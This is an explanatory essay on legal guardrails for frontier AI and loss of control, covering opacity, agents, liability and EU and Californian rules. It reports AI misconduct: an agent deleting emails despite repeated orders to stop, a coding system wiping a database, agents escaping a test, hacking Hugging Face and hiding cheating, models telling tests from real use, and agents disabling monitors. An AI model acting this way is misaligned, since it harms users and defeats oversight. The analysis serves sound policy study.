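# Legal guardrails for AI systems that people may not understand or control: what regulation can and cannot constrain

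## What does it mean to lose understanding or control of AI, and what can a law act on?

Legal guardrails for artificial intelligence (AI) are rules, enforceable by a court or a public authority, that limit how people build, supply and use AI systems. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems did one job. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some lawyers, scientists and politicians want the law to limit frontier development before systems act in ways that people can neither understand nor stop. The worry became more concrete in 2026, when AI agents broke out of company tests and entered other organisations' computers. Failing to understand a system and failing to stop it are separate problems with different causes, and a rule that helps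 with one may do nothing for the other.

### How developers make a model, and why they cannot fully explain it

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer wrote the code for that, and another programmer can find and read it.

Developers make a modern AI model differently, in stages that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts. They start with a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections each have a numerical strength, or weight. The network receives a piece of text and computes a guess at the next word. When the guess is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds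 of thousands of specialised chips. Whatever helps the network guess, such as what a verb is or where Texas is, ends up somewhere in the weights without anyone writing it in.

Developers then refine the result by rewarding outputs they like and penalising those they don't, alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. They can train the model towards a rule such as "never delete a file without asking", and they or the user can include the rule in the written instructions that the model receives with a task. But neither method forces the model to follow the rule the way a line of code would.

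Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, the light and the trellis, but not where each leaf goes. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a finished model contains vast tables of numbers that somehow carry out its tasks. The usual term for this is opacity, meaning that people, including the developers, cannot explain why a model produced a given output or action. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledged that the company did not understand how its models do most of what they do.

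This opacity is partial and shrinking. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can watch an internal signal for "Texas" switch on and then, together with "capital", trigger "Austin". Anthropic's researchers identified more than 30 million such signals in one mid-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion. The researchers needed special tools because most individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons work about as well as one of the main tools, and used that finding to build a method for tracing a model's computations.

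A model's explanation of its own reasoning is a poor substitute for examining its internals. Fortune (2025) reported a case in which a model's explanation described a calculation it had supposedly run, but Anthropic's researchers found no evidence of it when they examined the model.

### What an agent adds

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through software tools, without a person approving each step. Developers build one by connecting a model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model produces a plan, the software carries out a step, and the result goes back to the model, which then produces the next step.

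Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes a consultant who asked an agent to get some clothes to the dry cleaner. The agent emailed the cleaner, arranged a time, checked the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and reported that the job was done.

When no person checks an AI system's output before it takes effect, small errors add up. An engineer told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty. If errors are independent, such a system has about a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 37% over a hundred steps. The real odds of success are higher, because agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. Still, better agents won't necessarily botch fewer jobs, because people give them longer ones.

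### Losing one without the other

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a bank's annual report, and nobody at the company that made the model can say exactly why the summary uses one phrase rather than another or leaves out a footnote. The reader still hasn't lost any control, because they can check the original, ask again or close the window.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had the opposite experience in February 2026. She had used a tool named OpenClaw to set up an agent on her own computer, and told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete but do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails without her approval. Willison (2026) reproduced the messages Yue sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., in which she asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to, and then told it twice to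 stop, the second time in capitals. The deletion commands continued, and she had to run to the computer to stop them.

Yue knew what had gone wrong. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. This explains the first deletion better than it explains why her orders to stop had no effect, but it is much clearer than any explanation available for the bank summary. Cars are a simpler example of losing control of something people understand. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that American road-safety officials use "loss of control" to describe a car leaving the driver's intended path. People understand why cars skid, but drivers still run off the road.

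Yue's three minutes of typing also show why speed deserves separate attention. A stop button helps little if the damage is done before anyone can press it. Chesterman's *We, the Robots?*, a 2021 book on AI and the limits of law, treats speed, autonomy and opacity as distinct problems for a regulator.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), no AI company disputes that its systems are opaque, but the companies argue that people can tame or trust a technology without fully understanding it. Some experts add that human minds are opaque too, yet people constantly depend on one another. Amodei himself lists economies and brain development among the things people understand in principle, and sometimes control, without understanding the details.

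An opaque AI system may be under control without anyone being able to prove it. If engineers cannot understand how a model works internally, they cannot rule out behaviour they have not yet seen, so their confidence has to rest on testing the model and observing it from outside. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens that evidence.

### Degrees of loss of control

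In its broad sense, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the effective control of those responsible for it. The term covers events as different as the incident with Yue's inbox and human extinction. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who said the term remains "poorly defined to date".

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring some order. They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed each by severity (how many people it hurts, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it unfolds). From this they drew three degrees:

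- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Yue's case belongs here. So, on the face of it, does another of their examples, a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction, where four of the 12 scenarios end.

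The line between deviation and the bounded degree is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues based this figure on a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion of damage, and they adjusted for inflation. The assessment's threshold for floods, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, a tenth as much. An AI system could therefore cause $1 billion of damage to data and still be classed as deviation, the mildest category, if someone stopped it quickly.

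Another weakness of the scale is that it uses one monetary estimate for both severity and persistence, so it cannot capture a harm that does little financial damage but is very hard to stop. Its makers say that the boundaries are rough.

Definitions in official documents differ just as widely. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues think the wiped database would arguably meet that definition. It would not meet the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) considers control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system,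 which makes understanding part of the definition of control.

People can lose control of AI without the system resisting them. In what researchers call passive loss of control, people hand over decisions because the system seems trustworthy or a competitor has already done so, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the system works against oversight. Experts disagree sharply about whether extreme forms of this are plausible. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of the abilities and tendencies a system would need, and judged the case for active loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, which came from systems available up to mid-2025, and is not an estimate of how likely such a loss of control is.

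### Law works on people

Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, argues that law cannot directly control AI machines because it changes behaviour through human minds. Gervais illustrates this with a court, which can take away a person's assets or liberty but cannot make a crow fly west. The law can bind a company, which it treats as a person, but only because humans decide what the company does. AI systems are not legal persons, although there are proposals to bind them directly, so liability must fall on a human or a company.

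The comparison with opaque human minds also fails here. A judge can deter an employee from stealing without knowing what the employee is thinking, because the employee has wages to lose and wants to avoid prison. A model's weights have no wages to lose and no preference that a judge can rely on, so the law must act on someone connected to the model who can be deterred by penalties.

It is sometimes easy to say who is responsible for a harm. If a person sets an agent to disable a power grid, that person is responsible, whatever steps the agent chose. It is harder when someone sets a harmless goal and the system pursues it by harmful means. Gervais warns that the machine's choice may break the causal link that courts often require before awarding damages. Yue's agent harmed Yue herself. Had it deleted a client's records instead, the client could have blamed the company that trained the model,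 the people who wrote OpenClaw, or Yue, who gave the agent access to the mail.

Gervais expected that makers would get a machine to obey the law by embedding the rules in its code. A trained model has no place in its code for such rules, and Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Legislators can therefore require either a result, which no developer can guarantee, or steps such as testing and reporting, which a developer may follow fully and still produce a dangerous system.

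### Where a rule can take hold

People make decisions at every stage of a model's life, and a rule can attach to any of them.

| Point | Who is within reach | What a rule can require |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Makers of chips, data centre operators, data suppliers | Export permits, checks on customers |
| Training | The developer | Notice to an authority, security for the weights, a ceiling on computation |
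| Testing | The developer, outside evaluators | Tests for dangerous abilities, disclosure of the results |
| Release | The developer | A licence, published safety documents, a delay |
| Use | Businesses and individuals who run the system | Human supervision, limits on what the system may access |
| Incidents | Developers and users | Prompt reports, preserved records, a shutdown |
| Compensation | Whoever a court holds responsible | Payment to the victim |

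Most of these are advance rules, meaning duties that apply before any harm occurs. Compensation belongs to liability, which follows harm.

Regulating at the early points is attractive because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few organisations to watch, and their chips are hard to hide. Several laws therefore use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties begin. Two techniques make this approach less effective. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, which doesn't count as training computation. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

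Release is a natural point for a law to check a model, but a check at that point leaves gaps before and after. Companies run models internally before releasing them, and a duty that starts at release does not cover that use. After release, nobody can recall a model's weights if the developer has published them for anyone to download.

Compensation comes last and requires a loss that courts recognise. Legislators wrote many liability laws with death, injury and property damage in mind. Purely digital harm, such as an intrusion, stolen credentials or altered data, may involve none of these.

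### Four questions for any rule

Four questions apply to any law on AI: whom does it bind, what must they do, can anyone detect a breach, and what follows from one? A speed limit has a clear answer to each. It binds drivers and requires them to stay under a posted speed. A camera can catch those who don't, and they are fined.

An AI law that is reassuring in one respect often has a weakness in another that is easy to miss. It may bind every frontier developer in its territory but not developers abroad or the business that connects a model to a payment system. It may require "adequate" safeguards when no one has settled what would be adequate.

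Detection may be the hardest of the four. Developers know what went into training and what went wrong in testing, but they keep much of this private, sometimes for good commercial reasons. Inspectors who do gain access have the same difficulty understanding the system as the developer's own staff.

A fine or damages award can deter a company that expects to stay in business, if it exceeds what the company gained from the breach. Both suit deviation and much of bounded loss of control. They would not work against strict loss of control, because no court would be left to impose them, so anything the law can do about it must be done beforehand. Uuk and colleagues add that in the most severe scenarios, people might not even be able to detect the incident or trace its cause.

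## Why legislate before AI systems outrun human understanding?

Courts award damages after a loss, and authorities impose fines after a breach. People who want the law to limit AI in advance think this is too slow for frontier models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are coming to understand them.
2. Regulation usually relies on companies to foresee and control the risks of their products, and frontier developers can do this only in part.
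3. Nobody could undo some of the harms that these systems might cause.
4. Once a technology is entrenched, it is much harder to impose rules on it.
5. Legal limits should therefore come first.

Few people in this debate accept or reject the whole list. Some agree that the danger is real but expect lawmakers to handle it badly, and at least one legal theorist doubts that the law can hold this kind of power to account at all.

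### Capability and understanding

In September 2026 Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, suggest that his request began a new phase in the debate. Whether safety research is falling behind depends on how fast it advances compared with AI development, and researchers measure only one of these two rates well.

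METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. If that continued, a law that took two years to write and bring into force would regulate systems with a time horizon a hundred times longer than those the legislature had debated.

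These are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Uuk and colleagues rated an earlier METR study of time horizons as only weak evidence of general autonomy, because a model that programs well may still be bad at designing weapons or manipulating people.

There is no agreed measure of how well researchers understand AI models. They can identify more of a model's internal signals than they could a few years ago, but nobody can say whether they understand 3% of a frontier model or 30%. Understanding probably hasn't kept pace with anything that grows tenfold a year, though that is a judgement rather than a measurement. The case for legislating early doesn't depend on the gap between capability and understanding getting wider, only on it being large and still being there when much more capable systems arrive. METR's figures suggest that this will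 be soon.

### What regulators usually rely on

A company with a new drug can draw on established science about which risks to look for and how to run a trial. A regulator can buy a car and crash it to test its safety. If an aircraft's autopilot fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a person wrote.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that regulators of frontier models have none of these advantages. No science predicts what a new model will do. When researchers gave one model extra training on examples of insecure computer code, it also started advising people who were unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman, and nobody knows why. The companies that build the leading models hold most of what is known about them and protect it as a trade secret, and universities can't afford to build such models.

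Governments have always moved more slowly than industry, but Hadfield considers it new that they don't know enough to say what a company should do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of very large models to report the results of their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour), but it didn't specify which tests to run. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to industry-led standard-setting bodies. Private companies therefore end up deciding how much risk the public should bear. This is why Hadfield thinks AI will disrupt the methods of regulation, and why better-drafted rules of the usual kind won't be enough.

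Four advocacy groups made a similar complaint in a November 2026 lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026), the groups allege that the companies neither understand their AI systems nor know how to control them, and they quote leading figures at all five companies on the severity of the threat. The Center led a public statement against Anthropic that month, so it is not a neutral source.

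On the other side, Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks courts can manage with existing law. People who cause harm already have to pay for it, and criminals already face punishment, whatever technology they use. Khan, in *Slippery slop*, agrees that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and several judges have allowed such claims past the first stage. But Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, wants Congress to legislate and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems.

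The best-known breakout of 2026 gives Dickinson some support. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately disabled safety systems for the test. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* (2026) quotes the security researcher Dan Guido calling the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". A court could consider whether OpenAI was careless without a theory of how neural networks work.

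But the agents got out through a software flaw that OpenAI did not know about. The company could not foresee the route, though it could foresee that a capable agent might find some way out, and it could decide how secure to make the test. Similarly, developers of frontier models often can't promise how a model will behave, but they control where it runs, what it can reach and who monitors it. A legal duty can cover those choices even when nobody can explain the model.

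### Harms that nobody can undo

The owner of a database can restore it from a backup if an intruder deletes it, but can't make the contents secret again once the intruder has copied them. A developer whose model weights leak has the same problem. The most extreme irreversible harm is a permanent loss of human control.

Dickinson bases his case against early legislation largely on history, which is least helpful here. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. His examples include novels, comic books, film, radio and video games. These fears look silly now, but a society that had worried too little about comic books could have changed its mind later. Dickinson would rather let judges develop the law case by case, which works only if people survive the early cases and are still able to learn from them.

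The evidence for the irreversible harms is thin, and a critic may call them speculative. Uuk and colleagues used published accounts of how people might lose control to a power-seeking system to identify eight properties that would contribute, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and the ability to copy itself. They then looked for studies of each property in existing surveys and through online searches up to August 2025, but did not aim to be exhaustive. They favoured influential work and mostly left out blog posts and studies that tested a single model.

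Three authors independently scored each study on whether it really measured the property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. Where they disagreed, the majority decided. A study that failed any of the three criteria counted as speculative, whatever its findings.

Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible". The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. No study received the top rating for how well its results apply to real use. In one of the better-known studies, Lynch and colleagues put 16 models through staged crises in which a model could preserve its goal only through a harmful act. Many chose the harmful act, but they may have been solving the puzzle they were given rather than protecting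 themselves.

Uuk and colleagues point out that nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real. However, their selection probably made the evidence look stronger, since striking results attract more attention than null ones. The three authors who did the scoring all belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so their modest verdict did not serve the institute's cause.

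The review came out in October 2026 but did not grade evidence from that summer's breakouts. The breakouts matter because they happened on real organisations' computers, which the graded studies could not offer. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little sign in the Hugging Face case that the agents acted of their own volition. That is a bigger problem for the claim that the agents wanted power than for the case for legislation, because the same article accepts that the agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The case is good evidence of loss of control in the broad sense, but weak evidence of permanent loss of control, since the agents' activity inside Hugging Face lasted three days.

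### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described the timing problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early AI rules tend to stress the risk of waiting, while opponents tend to stress how little is known about the harms.

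In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare delaying regulation to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They argue that the United States never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores, cloud services and data brokers, all of which AI companies now build on. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, adds that delay gives a new set of billionaires time to get rich enough to influence the rules.

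In June 2026, however, the US government could still stop a company from offering a frontier model, although it had to use a law written for another purpose. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

Ignorance about AI is at least as easy to document. When the National Governors Association published principles for AI regulation in November 2026, Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reproduced a social media post reporting that four governors had acknowledged that government doesn't understand AI well enough to regulate it. Asking experts may not settle the matter either, because they disagree. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks,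 but Hadfield notes that Bengio and Hinton are sure that AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun is sure that the idea is ridiculous.

The EU's AI Act shows how new technology can overtake an early draft. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their uses, as product safety law does. But ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could be used for many purposes rather than one in particular, and legislators had to add rules for such systems late in the process.

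Mistakes in early laws may also last. The Civitas Institute argues that legislatures rarely repeal laws and that a premature law rules out other solutions. Dickinson fears that procedure will burden agencies so much that they stop updating their rules, and that the largest companies will end up shaping rules meant to restrain them. AI Central suspects the same of the audits and outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed in September 2026, because the leading developers can easily afford the compliance staff.

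These worries all came up in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state must not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and Newsom wanted rules based on firmer evidence.

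His point about small models was good, because developers can now train a capable small model on the outputs of a large one. But a bill that covered small developers too would have drawn the complaint that regulation favours big companies. Legislators can't fully satisfy both critics, because a spending threshold that spares small firms also leaves some capable models uncovered, and removing it would burden those firms.

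An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, defended SB 1047 and a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act. It conceded that critics were not exactly wrong about the bills' flaws, but argued that defeating such bills would probably lead to worse law or none. The warning about having no law proved too pessimistic in California, which enacted a frontier AI law with more emphasis on disclosure a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In September 2026, he signed two more bills that, according to AI Central, created the first state framework for independent AI audits.

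### Rules that leave room for error

Several legal scholars have tried to design laws that would do some good even if lawmakers misjudged the technology. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) identifies problems with relying on either courts or advance rules. Courts act only after someone has been harmed, which is too late, and they may struggle to blame a manufacturer for something an autonomous system did that nobody could foresee. Advance rules might also fail, because people could develop AI with little equipment, in scattered places, and without outsiders being able to spot the dangerous parts.

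Scherer proposed making certification voluntary and using liability as the incentive. The legislature would set the general principles, and a new agency would work out the details and certify AI systems. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken every precaution. Courts would decide who was responsible in each case.

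This avoids banning something that regulators don't understand, but it relies heavily on the agency's judgment. If the agency certifies a dangerous system by mistake, the company gets limited liability and the victims bear part of the loss. Strict liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Secret development looks harder than feared, because frontier models turned out to need chips that are hard to hide. Dickinson could fairly count that fear as another failed forecast, although Scherer did notice that large corporations were taking over the field and that this would make regulation easier.

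Skladany proposes that legislators pass laws now that take effect only if certain conditions are met. Safety duties would become stricter as models passed set levels of ability, and companies would know those duties in advance. Some developers have already made voluntary promises of this kind, but these carry no penalties and don't bind everyone. Choosing the trigger is difficult. METR reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and a law whose trigger can't be measured reliably will take effect at the wrong time or never.

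In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that anyone who wanted to deploy a frontier model in a country should first have to register it with the government. The developer would confidentially disclose the model's size, its training data, the tests it had undergone and any known dangers, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers check that a new recruit may legally work, so foreign developers would need to register too. The government could suspend a registration if a serious danger emerged. They suggested an initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and expected to change it.

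The register would help government learn enough to write better rules later. For the rules themselves, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". Government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license competing private regulators to work out the tests and requirements. Each AI company would have to hire one, and a private regulator that failed to deliver the outcome would lose its licence.

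Companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, and Hadfield relies on the threat of regulators losing their licences to prevent that. This could work for self-driving cars, where government can count the accidents and compare them with those of human drivers. It is much harder to see how it would work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because until one did, lax and strict regulators would have the same clean record.

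### Whether law can hold anything back

All of these proposals assume that a law could make a difference. Developers often say it could not, or at least act that way. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) describes companies acting rationally in a system that rewards speed, each thinking that if it doesn't build the next model, someone else will. *Radical Optionality* accepts that companies have their own good reasons to avoid a disaster, but argues that markets deal badly with risks that fall mostly on everyone else.

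Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, rejects the idea that unsafe development is bound to happen. Rubenstein argues that if Congress does not act, American states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Rubenstein also thinks the states are a safer place to start because, as *Call for State Regulation of AI* reports, power spread over many governments is harder for an industry to capture. Even so, ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported in September that nearly half the states had asked Congress for legislation.

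The claim that rapid AI development is inevitable looks less convincing now that the companies themselves talk about slowing down. Amodei's call was an appeal to competitors, and AI Central reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was open to slowing frontier development. If each company would slow down provided the others did too, a law that binds them all is an obvious solution. It would not bind developers abroad, which matters if there is a race with China. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no such race, and that it would not be worth running if there were. But even a reader who disagrees with them can support rules that hardly slow anyone down, such as incident reporting.

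Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the decisions of an autonomous agent are neither legal nor illegal, because the agent is not a legal person, lacks the kind of intention courts look for, and cannot be meaningfully punished. By contrast, when a company copies books from the internet to train a model, a court can decide whether the company broke the law. Veitch calls the agent's position "a-legality" and expects it to spread as governments and businesses come to depend on such systems. Some agents already run on blockchains with their own funds and no central operator, which makes them hard for states to detect and even harder to stop. Veitch thinks authoritarian governments will do no better than democratic ones.

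The law already deals with part of this problem. When a dog bites a postman, the owner may have to pay, even though nobody asks whether the dog acted legally. Hadfield proposes a similar approach for AI. Every agent would have to be registered to a person or company that others can sue, or perhaps one day be a legal person with its own assets, as a corporation is. Businesses would have to refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Veitch's argument is much stronger where nobody can find an owner and the agent doesn't need anyone's cooperation. But Veitch also says these systems begin as lawful products of identifiable companies and only later stop fitting the law's categories. That seems a reason to legislate while the companies still control them, though Veitch has little faith that this would work.

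### What kind of law the argument supports

The claims that AI capability is growing very fast and that developers cannot foresee everything their models will do both hold up well. They justify duties that would be worth having even if the worst predictions were wrong: registering frontier models, securing the places where companies test them, letting outsiders evaluate them and reporting serious incidents. Legislators' limited understanding of AI is not a reason to reject these rules, because most of them produce the information legislators lack. The governors' council that reportedly doubted government's understanding of AI also called for independent evaluations and incident reports, according to another post that Townhall reproduced.

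Irreversible harm from AI is possible, but the evidence doesn't yet show how likely it is. Uuk and colleagues think such evidence calls for more investigation rather than dismissal or alarm. It also gives legislators a reason to be stricter about steps a company can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, and to prepare tougher limits before they need them. It doesn't establish that the outright ban some campaigners want is justified.

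Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma apply to the timing of AI legislation. Governments can still intervene, as the Commerce Department did in June, but this may not stay easy, so legislatures should enact the basic duties soon. Any thresholds and technical standards will probably be wrong within a few years. A legislature can leave these to a body that can revise them quickly, and give them an expiry date to force a review.

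## What must developers of the most advanced AI do by law today?

Several of these basic duties are already law. The European Union's AI Act has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that apply from 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no comparable statute, only executive orders, agreements with companies and a draft bill.

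Most of these duties require developers to write down, publish and report information. Only the European rules come close to requiring a level of safety, and even under those rules the developer initially decides what is safe enough.

### Who falls under the EU's strictest rules

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

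A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. It can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than its training suggests, or harmless for some other reason. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The duties fall on the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. Selling online access or offering a download counts. A model used only inside the company can also count if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if it affects people's rights. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model that only helps the company's own researchers, because lawyers disagree about how far the Act's research exemption goes.

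A business that adapts another developer's model becomes responsible only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original, a threshold very few will come near. Developers who release a model under a free, open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

### What the Act and its Code of Practice require

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

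- test the model with state-of-the-art tools, which includes deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks of developing, selling and using it;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

None of this specifies which tests an engineer must run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, explains that legislators thought generative AI was too new for detailed requirements and left them to a Code of Practice. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show the Commission how else they meet the same duties, and the Commission judges whether their approach is adequate.

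Under the Code's safety chapter, developers identify a risk, estimate how likely and how severe it is, and decide whether it is acceptable, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the risk is unacceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the process. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

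Suppose a company's tests show that agents built on its new model sometimes switch off the monitoring software during long tasks. Under the Code, the company has to estimate the risk, perhaps move the monitor somewhere the agents can't reach, and test again, even if no customer has complained. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must also consider a model's tendencies and its access to tools, as well as its abilities. This matters for loss of control because a model that is harmless in a chat window may cause harm when it has a browser and passwords.

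The loop ends when signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model, based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists this measure in its comparison of companies' own safety policies with the Code. It is the closest these laws come to requiring a level of safety, but it is weak because each company first decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

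The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits this freedom somewhat. Signatories recognise that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company therefore can't rely on last year's tests just because they are cheaper. But "state of the art" is a relative standard, so a company that uses the best known way to keep an agent under control meets it even if that method is poor.

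The Code also requires independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS reports that industry thought the evaluation requirement went further than the Act itself.

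### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Commission could do little about a breach in the first year of these rules. It had told signatories that the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. That period is over, but developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission may now start an investigation by asking for documents, and refusing is enough to incur a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts, and demand access to the model, including source code. This partly answers Hadfield's complaint that the companies hold most of what is known about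 frontier models, though the Commission still needs staff who can understand what they receive.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then request changes, including safeguards if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores these requests, so they are binding in practice. A recall works only for a model that runs on servers the developer controls, not for one whose weights are already public.

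Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and must hear its side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

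Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) calls these powers significant, and as written they are. They let a public authority look inside a frontier model and demand changes that the developer's own safety policy doesn't provide for. No American state has given itself either power.

### One Californian law and two descendants

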